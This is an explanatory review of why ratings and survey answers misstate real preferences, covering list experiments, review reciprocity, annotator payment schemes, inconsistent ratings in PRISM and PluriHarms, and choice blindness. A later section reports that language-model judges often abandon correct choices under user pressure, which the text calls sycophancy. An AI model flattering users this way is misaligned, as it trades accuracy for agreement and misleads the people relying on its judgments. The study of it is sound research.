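Blair and colleagues argue that a question produces this kind of false answer only when the respondent

- has some audience in mind, such as the interviewer, a spouse in the next room or the state;
- believes that this audience can learn her answer, at least roughly;
- believes that the audience prefers a particular answer; and
- expects the wrong answer to cost her or someone else something, from embarrassment to prison.

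If any of these is missing, *S* is zero in the condition for a false yes. A Russian who disapproves of Putin may meet all four conditions if she suspects that the interviewer reports to the authorities. Someone who rates a restaurant under a made-up name usually meets none.

The choice of method depends partly on whom respondents are hiding their answers from. Researchers can let people fill in a secret ballot during the interview, or play the questions through headphones in a random order. This hides the answers from the interviewer and family without adding statistical noise, but it may not stop the authorities from later matching answers to names. Asking only how many items on a list apply, or using a random card to disguise each answer, protects people even from someone who obtains all the data. Neither helps when people won't admit a prejudice to themselves, because they will leave it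 out of their answers as well.

This extra protection requires a much larger sample. Blair and colleagues calculate that a typical list experiment needs 28,000 respondents to be as precise as a direct question to 2,000, because it is about 14 times as variable. With 1,000 respondents, the list comes closer to the truth only if the direct question is off by more than about 5.5 points. By this standard, 98 of the 264 experiments were so small that a direct question would probably have been more accurate.

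A survey in Kenya after the 2007 election shows how noisy these estimates can be. The counts that Blair and colleagues reprint give estimates of 20% for voters who received money from a party or politician and 23% for those who voted for someone because of such money. The second group can't be larger than the first, but each estimate has a margin of error of about 10 points.

Researchers can halve the variance of the estimate by giving everyone two lists. Half the respondents see the sensitive item on one list and half see it on the other, so everybody helps to measure it. Researchers can also reduce the variance by choosing control items that tend to offset each other, so that people who count one often leave out another.

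### From groups to individuals

A list experiment estimates how far a group's public answers differ from its private ones, but it can't identify who lied. If a respondent in the treatment group counts two politicians, researchers can't tell whether the ruler is one of them. This uncertainty is meant to encourage honest answers. Researchers can infer an individual's answer only when the respondent counts all the politicians on the list or none of them.

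The gap is also a net figure. If 10% of a population hide their disapproval of a ruler and another 10% hide their approval, perhaps because their neighbors belong to the opposition, the two errors cancel and the gap is zero. Comparing the gaps of different groups could reveal this, but it requires very large samples. Even a difference in private approval between two groups must exceed 20 points for a list experiment with 2,000 people to have a good chance of detecting it.

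Baik and Shen (2025), in *Retrieving True Preference under Authoritarianism*, try to get closer to individuals' true views with a statistical method that groups respondents by their pattern of answers to many questions. The groups are true supporters of the regime, candid non-supporters and people who falsify their preferences. For instance, someone might praise the government in general while complaining about most of what it does. That pattern is grounds for suspicion, but a person can sincerely hold that mix of opinions.

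None of these methods reaches people who refuse to take part. In the Russian surveys of 2020 to 2022, between 43% and 54% of the people approached cooperated. If Putin's opponents were more likely than his supporters to refuse, both the direct question and the list experiment overstated his support, and comparing their results would not reveal the error.

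## When raters are watched, paid or polite

The methods for finding hidden disapproval all keep a respondent's answer from somebody, but everyday ratings seldom do. A seller may see which buyer complained, an author can see who liked a post, and an employer can check how each annotator (a person paid to rate or label material) judged each item. What a rating reveals about the rater's preference depends on who can see it and what the rater expects from them.

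### Earlier votes on display

Visitors to a website often see how others have voted before they vote themselves. Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor tested whether this affects their votes on a news site where readers vote comments up or down. Their experiment covered 101,281 comments over five months, according to MIT News. The researchers gave each new comment an extra up-vote, an extra down-vote or neither at random, so the three groups of comments were equally good on average.

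An extra up-vote made readers 32% more likely to vote a comment up and raised final scores by 25% on average, according to the abstract that The Living Library reprints. The 32% is a relative increase, so if 50 of every 1,000 readers would otherwise have voted a comment up, 66 would after the extra vote. Other readers corrected extra down-votes, so these did not build up in the same way.

Taylor (2013), in a *Science* paper on social influence bias, concludes that ratings depend on the votes that came before them. Two equally good comments can end up with different scores because different readers happened to vote first.

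These readers may have been voting sincerely, because a high score can make people like a comment more as well as make them reluctant to disagree. The extra votes also drew more people into voting, and since readers of this site tended to vote up, higher turnout alone would raise the score. Muchnik and his colleagues found that changed opinions and higher turnout both contributed to the effect, which varied with the topic and with whether readers were looking at the opinions of friends or enemies.

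Seeing the current score can influence people even when they vote anonymously, so a site could hide it until each reader has voted. Otherwise, 100 approvals that followed an early lead are weaker evidence of what people want than 100 given independently, and collecting more votes doesn't help if later voters copy earlier ones.

### When the other side can answer back

In marketplaces, raters can also face pressure from the person they are rating. On eBay, buyers and sellers used to rate each other as positive, neutral or negative, and each side could see the other's rating as soon as it appeared. A seller could wait for the buyer's rating and then reply in kind. Suppose a dissatisfied buyer values warning others at 2 points and avoiding a negative rating on her own record at 5. If she thinks the chance of retaliation is above 40%, she is better off not complaining. She could stay silent,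 but a positive rating might get her one in return, so she has some reason to approve of a seller she would like to warn people about.

In *Engineering Trust* (2013), Gary Bolton, Ben Greiner and Axel Ockenfels found signs of this behavior in eBay's records. Buyers' and sellers' ratings of each other tended to match, and when a buyer complained, the seller often complained soon afterwards. They tested two remedies in laboratory markets, and both made the ratings more informative. One hid both ratings until both sides had submitted them, and the other let buyers give an additional, anonymous rating that sellers couldn't return. eBay introduced anonymous detailed ratings of sellers in 2007, and a year later it stopped sellers from giving buyers negative ratings.

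Airbnb, where guests and hosts review each other, tried the other remedy. Andrey Fradkin, Elena Grewal and David Holtz describe the experiment in *Reciprocity and Unveiling in Two-Sided Reputation Systems* (2021). For some users, Airbnb hid reviews until both sides had written one or the time for reviewing had run out, while for others it published each review immediately, as before. Hiding the reviews reduced retaliation and the returning of favors, and it lowered ratings. It also led more people to write a review, perhaps because they were curious about what the other side had written.

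Publishing guest and host reviews at the same time removes only the guest's fear that the host will answer a bad review with another. The host still reads the review, so a guest who spent a pleasant evening with the host may be too embarrassed to mention the broken shower.

Some raters also go easy on people out of kindness. In *Reputation Inflation* (2022), Apostolos Filippas, John Horton and Joseph Golden studied an online labor market in which clients rate the workers they hire. Public ratings rose for years, and better work explained only part of the rise. Clients didn't want to harm the workers, and how much a rating harms a worker depends on the ratings others receive. A 4-star rating does no damage when 4 is usual, but it can keep a worker from getting the next job when the usual rating is 4.8. A considerate client then gives 5, which pushes the usual rating up further.

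The market had also asked clients for private feedback, which was more critical. When it began to publish averages of this feedback without identifying the clients, those scores started to rise as well. Anonymity didn't prevent this, because clients still knew that a bad score would hurt the worker. Like strategic voters, such clients choose ratings for their consequences, so their approval is better evidence that they wish the worker well than that they liked the work.

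### Hiding who liked a post

In June 2024 the social platform X, formerly Twitter, stopped showing people which posts others had liked. The company said it wanted to protect users' privacy, and a pop-up message told users that liking more posts would improve their feeds (Fortune, 2024). If fear of being seen had kept people from liking embarrassing or divisive posts, likes for those posts should have gone up after the change.

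Chuai, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *When “Likers” Go Private*, looked for such a rise in 154,122 posts by 1,068 accounts, from eight weeks before the change to four weeks after. They classed four groups as risky to like in public: politicians, political influencers, people on a list of extremists, and performers on the adult site OnlyFans. Actors, singers, gamers and technology influencers were the comparison group. If likes for the risky and comparison accounts would otherwise have changed in the same way, any extra rise for the risky accounts is due to privacy.

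The extra rise was 1.0% (95% confidence interval −2.3% to 4.3%). The researchers also compared likes with reposts, which stayed public, on the risky accounts alone. Likes fell by 1.0% relative to reposts (interval −2.5% to 0.5%). Relative to the comparison group, likes rose by 6.3% for extremists and 12.5% for left-leaning influencers. But neither group's likes rose detectably relative to its reposts, so the increases probably came from these accounts getting more attention of every kind.

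Chuai and colleagues' intervals are too wide to support their conclusion that the true effect was nil. They treat a change of less than 1% as too small to matter, but the comparison between accounts is consistent with a rise of 2% or 3%, though not 10%.

Users' own statements suggest that making likes private would increase them by about 10%. In a survey experiment, 203 American users of X rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to like posts on various topics if their likes were public and if they were private. For six controversial topics, privacy raised the average rating by 3.3 to 5.1 points. The rating for posts about immigration, for example, rose from 38.6 to 43.7. Ratings showed no clear change for posts about art and hunger charities but rose by 3.7 points for posts about pop culture, so controversy can't be the only reason people hold back.

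The increases for all six topics are statistically significant when tested by how much each person's answer changed, which is the right test because the same people answered about both public and private likes. Chuai and colleagues say the group averages did not change significantly, because the confidence intervals for public and private likes overlap. The survey's main weakness is that it asked people to imagine their behavior. Respondents could also guess what the researchers expected, because they answered the same question twice with only the privacy changed.

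Users may also have been slow to change because they didn't know about the new rule. About 46% of the survey's participants first learned of it from the survey. But those who had heard of it through the news or posts on X gave similar answers, so ignorance probably explains only part of the gap between what people said and what happened. Chuai and colleagues suggest the gap also exists because people often don't do what they say they intend to, and because a small number of very active or automated accounts produce many of the likes on X. Automated accounts and people using made-up names have no reputation to protect.

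Even after the change, authors can still see who liked their posts. This matters little to someone who secretly admires a politician and fears what colleagues would think, but a great deal to someone who likes a friend's dull holiday photos to please the friend. X's experience therefore provides little evidence about likes that people give out of politeness.

A change in the number of likes is a net figure, like the gap in a list experiment. Some people may have started liking posts they had been afraid to endorse, while others stopped liking posts they had only wanted to be seen endorsing. Separating the two effects would require data on individual users, which the researchers did not have.

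### Politeness to a machine

People may praise a cook's soup to spare the cook's feelings. In two studies published in 1999, Clifford Nass, Youngme Moon and Paul Carney tested whether people are similarly polite to computers. In each study, 30 people completed a task with a computer and then rated its performance either on that computer, on an identical one, or on paper. Those who used the same computer gave higher and less varied ratings. This was true both for computers that used text and for those that used voices.

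In *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, Heyselaar (2023) closely repeated an early version of the experiment. CASA ("computers are social actors") is the theory that people automatically apply social rules to computers. The computer showed participants 20 facts about American culture and gave them a 12-question test. It then showed everyone a score of eight correct answers, along with messages praising its own teaching. The participants then rated the sessions on 21 adjectives such as "helpful" and "friendly".

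In the original study, published in 1994, the average rating was 5.6 on the same computer and 4.5 on a different one. Heyselaar, with 132 participants instead of 20, found an average of 5.7 on both. A sample of that size can't rule out a small effect, but the result makes a difference of more than about a third of a standard deviation unlikely, and the original difference was much larger.

Heyselaar suggests that people treat a technology as a social being only while it is new. The original participants had used computers mostly for email and word processing, and a machine that commented on their work was new to them. Earlier studies fit this pattern loosely. Some found social responses to a talking navigation system in 2005 and to the voice assistant Alexa, while others found none to a text chatbot in 2003 or to robots in 2021. But groups of ten people can easily differ a lot by chance,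 so the original effect may have been smaller than it looked. We can't tell from the replication whether people changed or the first result was partly luck. Heyselaar also notes that people today may assume all computers share their data, in which case they might have been polite on both machines.

By contrast, Schneider's *Voice Assistants are Social Actors* (2022) reports that participants rated a smart speaker more favorably when they gave the ratings to the speaker itself than when they entered them on a separate computer. But speaking to a voice instead of using a screen may account for part of the difference.

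Survey researchers have long found the opposite. Tourangeau, Couper and Steiger (2001), in *Social Presence in Web Surveys*, point out that people answer sensitive questions more honestly on a computer than with an interviewer, even when the computer has a voice. Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) found that people tried harder to make a good impression when they believed their interviewer was human than when they believed it was a computer.

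The two sets of findings are compatible. People may be less polite to a computer than to a person but still somewhat polite, especially if the computer resembles a person. *Understanding Users' Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence Applications*, a review of research, lists an experiment in which people gave more socially desirable answers to a survey chatbot with human touches than to a plain one. They also enjoyed the conversation more and disclosed more about themselves, so a friendlier interviewer may draw out both more information and more flattery.

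The way people write to language-model chatbots suggests that they don't respond to them socially. *Mind the Gap* (2025) found that messages to human agents scored 14.5% higher on politeness and formality than messages to language-model assistants. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) classified 250,000 conversations and found that 81.5% of users were blunt, meaning they gave terse commands without any softening. Only 5.6% were polite, and 0.4% were deferential. By contrast, *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* predicts that people will respond to chatbots socially because chatbots are newer than desktop computers and much better at conversation.

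People who don't write "please" to a chatbot are probably not very worried about its feelings, but they may still give it polite rather than honest ratings. Leaving out "please" saves effort, whereas choosing a thumbs down over a thumbs up doesn't. A direct test would have people finish a conversation with a chatbot and then give a yes-or-no rating by telling that chatbot, telling a different one, or pressing a button on a separate page. If approval were higher only when people told the chatbot they had just used, politeness would be the likely cause.

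Until someone runs such a test, the separate button is the safest design. It also makes clear that the rating goes to the developer, although this gives the rater another audience to consider. An employee rating a chatbot her employer built may care little about the chatbot but a lot about who in the company reads the ratings.

### Paid to agree

Unlike ordinary users, annotators have an employer and usually written guidelines. If a guideline says that a good answer must be short and mention risks, an annotator who enjoys long answers may reject one because it breaks the rule. She isn't falsifying her preference, because nobody asked for it. She is honestly judging whether the text meets the guideline, and a developer who takes her rating as a sign of what she likes is misreading it.

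Supervision gives annotators another reason to set their own opinions aside. Employers usually can't check whether a judgment of taste is right, so they check whether it matches other people's. When OpenAI recruited annotators for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, it tested applicants partly on how often they agreed with its own researchers, with 75% as a flexible cutoff (Ouyang et al., *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022).

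Suppose two annotators, Ann and Ben, each earn a dollar if their ratings of a chatbot's answer match. Half of the chatbot's answers are popular, and each annotator privately likes 90% of them. The other half are divisive, and each likes 60% of those. Neither annotator knows which kind of answer they are rating.

In a set of 200 answers, 100 are popular and 100 are divisive. Ann dislikes 10 of the popular ones and 40 of the divisive ones. Of those 50, Ben likes 9 popular ones and 24 divisive ones, or 33 altogether. So when Ann dislikes an answer, there is a 66% chance that Ben likes it. If Ben rates honestly, Ann earns an average of 34 cents when she truthfully says no and 66 cents when she falsely says yes.

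Ben faces the same choice. If both raters try to earn as much as they can, they approve everything and always collect the dollar, and their ratings no longer carry any information about the answers. An employer who looks only at the rate of agreement would see an improvement, from 67% with honest ratings to 100%.

Paying for agreement works better when a problem is obvious. If Ann notices that an answer gives the wrong date for a famous event, Ben probably will too, so she can expect a bonus for rejecting it. She has an incentive to lie when she knows that most people wouldn't share her objection. Agreement bonuses therefore remove minority tastes from the data but keep objections to obvious errors.

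### Paying for honest answers

Other payment schemes reward honesty instead of agreement. In 2005, Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed peer prediction, which treats one rater's rating as a forecast of another's and pays the first rater according to how good the forecast is.

In the example, Ben likes 78% of the answers that Ann likes and 66% of those that she dislikes. A yes from Ann therefore counts as a forecast that Ben will approve with probability *q* = 0.78, and a no counts as a forecast of *q* = 0.66. Her payment in dollars is

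1 − (*b* − *q*)²

where *b* is 1 if Ben approves and 0 if he doesn't. This gives four possible payments:

| Ann's rating | Ben approves | Ben rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 95 cents | 39 cents |
| No | 88 cents | 56 cents |

When Ann dislikes an answer, she expects a 66% chance that Ben will approve it. An honest no then earns her 77.6 cents on average, compared with 76.1 for a false yes. When she likes an answer, an honest yes earns her 82.8 cents on average, compared with 81.4 for a false no. Honesty earns her more in both cases, even though Ben will probably approve either way, because by saying no she loses little if he approves and gains a lot if he doesn't.

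The advantage is only about a cent and a half per rating, and the employer has to know the probabilities of 78% and 66% before setting the payments. Honesty is best for Ann only if Ben is honest too. If they both approve everything, each earns 95 cents per answer, compared with an average of about 82 cents when both are honest.

Dražen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, doesn't require the employer to know the probabilities. It asks every rater for an opinion and also for a prediction of how many others will hold each opinion. A rater who gives answer *k* receives the score

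ln(*x̄ₖ* / *ȳₖ*) + *α* Σⱼ *x̄ⱼ* ln(*yⱼ* / *x̄ⱼ*)

Here *x̄ₖ* is the share of raters who gave answer *k*, and *ȳₖ* is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share. The rater's own predictions are *yⱼ*, one for each possible answer *j*, and *α* is a positive number that sets how much predictions count.

The part before the plus sign, called the information score, is positive when an answer is more common than people predicted. The part after it rewards accurate predictions and is zero for a perfect prediction and negative for any other.

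Suppose a large number of annotators with the same tastes as Ann and Ben rate each answer honestly. Those who like an answer predict 78% approval and those who dislike it predict 66%. The information scores are then:

| Kind of answer | Rating | Actual share | Average prediction | Information score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular | Yes | 90% | 77% | +0.16 |
| Popular | No | 10% | 23% | −0.83 |
| Divisive | Yes | 60% | 73% | −0.20 |
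| Divisive | No | 40% | 26% | +0.42 |

Of the 50 answers Ann dislikes, 40 are divisive, so an answer she dislikes has an 80% chance of being divisive. For such an answer, her expected information score is 0.8 × 0.42 − 0.2 × 0.83, or 0.17, if she honestly says no, and −0.12 if she falsely says yes. For an answer she likes, her expected score is 0.02 if she honestly says yes and −0.33 if she falsely says no.

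With *α* = 1, her prediction of 66% for a divisive answer lowers her score by another 0.01, because the true figure is 60%. A rater who liked the same answer and predicted 78% would lose 0.08.

The method works because people reasonably treat their own opinion as evidence about other people's. Ann's dislike makes her expect 34% of raters to reject the answer, while raters who like it expect only 22%. She therefore expects the group as a whole to underestimate how common her opinion is, and an opinion that is more common than people predicted earns a high score.

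Raters can't profit here by approving everything, as they can in peer prediction. If all raters say yes and everyone predicts it, the information score is ln(1/1), which is zero, while honest raters earn slightly more than zero on average. Prelec proved that no other stable pattern of answers gives a higher expected information score than honesty. The proof assumes a very large group of raters who start from the same beliefs and update them by Bayes' rule. Real annotators may have quite different ideas about what others like. Few could work out from the formula that honesty pays, so an employer would have to persuade them.

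### Why payment leaves the audience in place

Both methods assume that raters care only about the payment. If a supervisor can see Ann's ratings, she also cares about the supervisor's reaction. She loses money by giving a false yes, but she may still give one if the social payoff *S* is larger than the loss. For example, if each point of Prelec's score is worth a dollar, an honest no earns her about 30 cents more than a false yes. She will still say yes if she thinks that pleasing the supervisor is worth 50 cents.

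The employer could double the payment to about 60 cents, which would be enough in this case. But the employer doesn't know how much pressure Ann feels, and if she fears for her job, no reasonable bonus per rating would be large enough.

Pressure on the other raters makes the problem worse. Suppose Ben approves everything because the supervisor is watching him too. Under peer prediction, Ann earns 95 cents for a yes and 88 for a no, so a scheme meant to reward honesty pays her more to lie along with him. The truth serum has a similar weakness, because Ann's private opinion no longer helps her predict what others will say in public.

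Hiding individual ratings from the supervisor deals with the pressure directly. A computer can calculate the payments and show the supervisor only the totals. Individual payments also have to stay hidden, because each amount in the peer prediction table corresponds to one combination of ratings. Anyone who saw that Ann had earned 56 cents would know that she had said no. An employer who wants to check the quality of her work then needs another method, such as including a few answers with planted errors.

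An employer could test whether annotators give in to this pressure by telling a random half of them that supervisors will read their individual ratings and the other half that nobody will. Both groups would rate the same answers under the same guidelines. If the first group approved answers more often, the difference would show how much expecting a supervisor to read the ratings raises approval, provided that the second group believed what it was told.

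## Ratings with no settled or informed preference behind them

Hiding ratings from supervisors lets annotators report their private preferences, but on some questions they may have none. A rater without a preference isn't falsifying one when she presses thumbs up, and asking her again in private won't produce a truer answer. Her liking *L* has no settled value, so her rating depends on the noise *e* and the details of the question. Privacy also doesn't help when a rater sincerely approves an answer because she wrongly believes it is correct.

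### Opinions formed while answering

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people's answers to questions on several political issues barely predicted their answers to the same questions months later. Many of them apparently had no opinion, and answers of this kind are called non-attitudes. People give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and survey results can change a great deal when "I don't know" is an option.

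Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that ratings of chatbot answers contain non-attitudes too. One person said "Hello" to a chatbot, got a friendly offer of help, and rated this same reply 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. A settled preference seems unlikely to explain all three scores.

Other people have relevant views but haven't combined them into a verdict. The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people often construct a preference while answering, from whatever considerations come to mind. In a 1971 experiment he ran with Sarah Lichtenstein, people chose one gamble over another but then put a higher value on the one they had turned down. Similarly, a chatbot user who asked whether the rapper Kanye West is a good role model rated the same neutral answer 87 one time and 54 another, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive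 the second.

A measurement artifact comes from the rating process, for example when people misunderstand the scale or don't read the answer. One chatbot repeated a user's question word for word. The user rated this reply 47 one time and 1 another time, and probably hadn't read it before giving the 47.

### Rating the same answer twice

Ghafouri and colleagues propose four checks for telling real preferences from these other responses. A developer can ask the same question later, reword it, change the order of the options, or compare a person's ratings of related items. None of these checks shows when two annotators understand the question differently. If one always takes "helpful" to mean informative and the other always takes it to mean comforting, both will pass all four checks.

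The researchers applied the first check to PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023 in which people talked to 21 language models and rated the answers from 1 to 100. They found 683 pairs of ratings in which one person had judged nearly the same exchange twice. In 136 of these (20%), the scores differed by at least 15 points. The prompt, the answer and the model were identical in 44 cases, where the average difference was 35 points. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the 44 cases into four categories:

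| Category | Example | Scores | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | A friendly reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 | 25 |
| Constructed preference | A neutral answer about Kanye West | 87, 54 | 14 |
| Measurement artifact | A reply that only repeats the question | 47, 1 | 4 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person | 63, 85 | 1 |

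They suggest training on genuine preferences, leaving out non-attitudes or giving them less weight, asking better questions where people form their preferences as they answer, and fixing the rating task where it produces artifacts.

The researchers sorted the inconsistent ratings by judgment, asking what kind of exchange each one concerned, whether the answer was clearly good or bad, and whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about it. They classed all 18 greetings and similar exchanges as non-attitudes. They cite the close link between content and category as evidence that the categories are meaningful, but they used content to assign the categories, which partly produced the link. They acknowledge that other researchers might classify some cases differently, and that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can look the same. Because they examined only inconsistent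 ratings, they can't say how common non-attitudes are overall.

Some of the 25 non-attitudes may reflect real judgments about how an answer compared with the others shown. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) explain in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* that PRISM's participants rated up to four models' answers to each opening message. The typical gap between a person's highest and lowest score in one conversation was 52 points, so people used much of the scale to separate the answers. The same plain greeting could therefore score 100 beside three broken replies and 10 beside three better ones. Ghafouri and colleagues matched ratings by prompt, answer and model, but not by the competing answers.

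In *PluriHarms* (2026), 100 annotators in the United States rated prompts, not chatbot answers, for harm from 0 to 100. Three pairs of prompts asked for much the same thing in different words. An annotator's two scores for a pair were within 15 points of each other in 71% of cases and more than 30 points apart in 17%. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version of it.

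Large changes in individual ratings can cancel out in a group's average. Two versions of a question about finding weaknesses in an app averaged 48 and 49, although 22% of the annotators rated them more than 30 points apart. The two reactor prompts averaged 80 and 65, so the wording shifted the average itself, and a larger sample wouldn't correct that.

The paper also reports that 36% of all 673 pairs of harm ratings were inconsistent. This overstates the problem because it counts every gap of 15 points or more, even between prompts that differ in harm. For example, annotators rated a request for pupils' personal details 23 points higher, on average, than a question about how their school records grades. When the researchers counted only large gaps between equivalent prompts and clear reversals of the expected order, the figure fell to 12%.

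### Does inconsistency prove that there is no preference?

A person with a clear leaning can often contradict herself. If she approves an answer with probability *p* each time she sees it, two of her ratings will differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). If *p* is 75%, they differ 37.5% of the time, compared with 50% for someone who rates by tossing a coin.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked ten people to compare pairs of chatbot answers and then to judge them again three days later. They preferred the same answer both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. At least two explanations fit this figure:

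- People have a favorite in every pair and pick it 80% of the time. They then agree with themselves in 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%, of cases.
- People have a fixed preference in 36% of the pairs and guess in the rest. They then agree with themselves in 0.36 + 0.64 × ½, or 68%, of cases.

If the first explanation is right, a developer can find people's favorites by asking them several times and taking the most common answer. If the second is right, people have no favorite in most pairs. Asking a third time wouldn't show which is right, because under either explanation people would give the same answer all three times in 52% of cases. With four rounds, they would give the same answer every time in 41% of cases under the first explanation and 44% under the second, but detecting that difference reliably would take more than a thousand pairs.

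How strongly people say they prefer an answer is a more practical guide to whether they will choose it again. People chose the same answer again 74% of the time when they had called it "much better" in the first session, compared with 59% when they had called it "slightly better". The researchers therefore used only the strong preferences to test their models.

People can also change their minds for good reasons. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked 404 people over at least three sessions which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Six of the comparisons were repeated, and on these people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, more often in the harder cases. Some participants seemed to settle on a simpler rule, while others varied at random. Someone who has reconsidered does have a preference, but their old answer misrepresents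 it. Most answers held steady, though, even though presumably few participants had ever had to allocate a kidney.

Chen and colleagues analyzed 29,347 PRISM ratings by 1,396 people and found that people differed consistently in how much they rewarded certain features, especially length. Those who asked for shorter answers in their written comments, even in earlier conversations, also gave length less weight in their ratings. A person can therefore rate greetings almost at random and still reliably prefer short answers.

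Individual preferences are hard to use. People had a median of six conversations each, too few to measure one person's tastes well. Adding personal information improved predictions of people's choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of all users together improved them by 1.11 points.

### Removing the inconsistent raters

When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators from PluriHarms, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of the prompts. The more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts as more harmful than the less consistent half did, by an average of 13.19 points out of 100. The paper's summary gives about 13 points as the shift in average ratings from filtering, but if the halves are equal in size, removing the less consistent half raises the overall average by only 6.6 points.

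Even so, the result means inconsistent ratings aren't just random errors around a view everyone shares. If they were, the two halves would have had about the same average. Age, politics, personality and similar traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so a developer couldn't avoid it by recruiting different people. The researchers add that the inconsistency persisted among annotators who had passed attention checks.

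The consistent annotators were not necessarily right. Someone who rates almost every prompt 95 can hardly give the same prompt two ratings 15 points apart, while someone who uses the whole scale easily can. Removing inconsistent annotators may therefore remove some who draw distinctions and keep some who condemn nearly everything. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model.

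### Failing to notice a swapped choice

A different test is to ask people whether an earlier statement still represents them. *PRISM-X* (2026) showed 530 of PRISM's participants what they had written roughly 22 months earlier about how an AI model should behave, and 92% agreed it still reflected their preferences. That figure may overstate how stable their views are, because people often accept a choice as their own when told they made it.

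In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people which of two faces they preferred, secretly swapped the faces, and asked them to explain their choice. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and often gave detailed reasons for a choice they hadn't made. The researchers called this choice blindness. In a later study, which secretly reversed people's answers to moral and political questions, people noticed between a third and a half of the reversals.

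*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) repeated the experiment with chatbot answers. Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs of answers and sometimes had to explain their choice on the next page. Four times per worker, that page showed the answer they had rejected, under a heading that said they had selected it. The workers objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 workers objected to none.

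One participant chose an answer explaining that people call Lucifer the morning star because of the planet Venus. When the page then showed the answer they had rejected, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

But many people who didn't object still seemed to remember their real choice. Wu used language models to sort the 200 explanations and then checked the results by hand:

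| What the explanation described | Share |
|---|---|
| The participant objected to the swap | 9% |
| The answer the participant had really chosen | 34.5% |
| The swapped answer | 21% |
| Nothing specific to either answer | 35.5% |

Only about a fifth of the explanations clearly defended the wrong answer. Nine participants never objected during the task but described the swaps in a questionnaire afterwards. They may have suspected a technical fault or not wanted to complain. The answers may also have been close in quality, which would give participants little reason to remember which one they clicked. Participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

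Wu's experiment shows that many of these choices left only a weak impression, and that asking annotators to explain a choice is a poor way to check whether they meant it. The 91% doesn't estimate how many labels are wrong, because ordinary rating software stores the original click, and Wu's swap came after it.

### Language models as judges

Developers can also use language models instead of people to compare answers. Wu tested fifteen such judges, all from 2025 or earlier, by calmly telling them that they had preferred the answer they had rejected. Nine accepted the false claim in at most 1.5% of trials, and the other six accepted it in 4% to 33%.

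The models could look back at what they had written, so catching the error didn't require a stable preference. When Wu had them first state their choice without giving reasons, four became much more likely to accept the false claim. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six others still caught almost every error.

In another condition, Wu described the model's choice correctly but said the other answer was much better and asked the model to reconsider. The median judge then switched in 91.4% of trials, based on thirteen of the fifteen judges because a coding error had mixed the two conditions for the other two. Wu calls this switching sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter a user at the expense of accuracy. A judge that changes its answer this easily adds little to the opinion of the person questioning it.

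### Why a reward model can look healthy on bad labels

Wu also tested how unreliable labels affect a reward model by swapping the preferred and rejected answers in a random share of the training data. Accuracy, the usual quality check, is the share of test pairs in which the model scores the answer people preferred higher. In the smaller of two models, accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of the labels swapped, 2.5 points with 20%, and 4.5 points with 30%. At 50%, where the labels carry no information, it fell by 17.4 points, to the level of guessing.

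Randomly swapping labels does little damage to accuracy because it shrinks a majority without reversing it. Suppose 80% of people prefer answer A to answer B. If 30% of the labels are swapped, A still wins 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 62%, of the recorded comparisons. A model trained on these labels should still score A higher. But the standard method sets the gap between the two scores to the logarithm of the odds that A wins, so the gap falls from ln(0.80/0.20) = 1.39 to ln(0.62/0.38) = 0.49.

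In Wu's experiment, the average gap halved when 16% of the labels were wrong for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one. To see whether this mattered in use, Wu generated 64 answers to each of 200 prompts and had the reward models pick the best. The benefit of picking shrank as the share of wrong labels grew, and disappeared at 50%. But the scores the corrupted models gave their own picks kept rising, so a developer watching only those scores would have seen steady progress.

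Errors do more harm on close calls. Wu nearly destroyed the reward signal by reversing the 30% of pairs that were closest in quality, while reversing the 30% with the clearest difference left most of it intact. This is worrying because people are least consistent about slight preferences. But raters who merely guess would get about half of the close pairs right, so guessing should do less damage than reversing them all.

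### What carries over to single ratings

Wu's participants chose between two answers, while a user giving a thumbs rating judges one. A choice is most easily reversed when the user likes both answers about equally, and a thumbs rating when the answer is close to her threshold for approval. Suppose that threshold is 5, and she likes answer A at 7 and answer B at 6. A small change of mood could reverse her choice between them, but she would still approve both. If she likes answer C at 5.2 and answer D at 2, she will almost always choose C over D, but her approval of C could easily turn into a rejection. So if she doesn't notice that A and B have been swapped, that doesn't mean her approvals are unreliable. A direct test would be to show people a thumbs down where they had given a thumbs up and ask them to explain it.

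A yes-or-no rating would also hide some of the instability in PRISM. If scores above 50 count as a yes, the answer about Kanye West stays a yes and the repeated question stays a no. But another user rated the same accurate explanation of geocaching, a kind of treasure hunt, 89 and then 15, so that rating would change from yes to no.

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) compared human ratings of single answers from 1 to 7 with choices between the same answers, and found that the two disagreed in 58% of 500 comparisons. Some of this disagreement comes from lost detail rather than missing preferences. Annotators gave many answers a 7, and two equal ratings count as a disagreement whenever someone prefers one of the answers. The rest suggests that the format affects what people pay attention to. In one example, annotators rated the more detailed answer higher, but chose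 the more accurate one when they compared the two.

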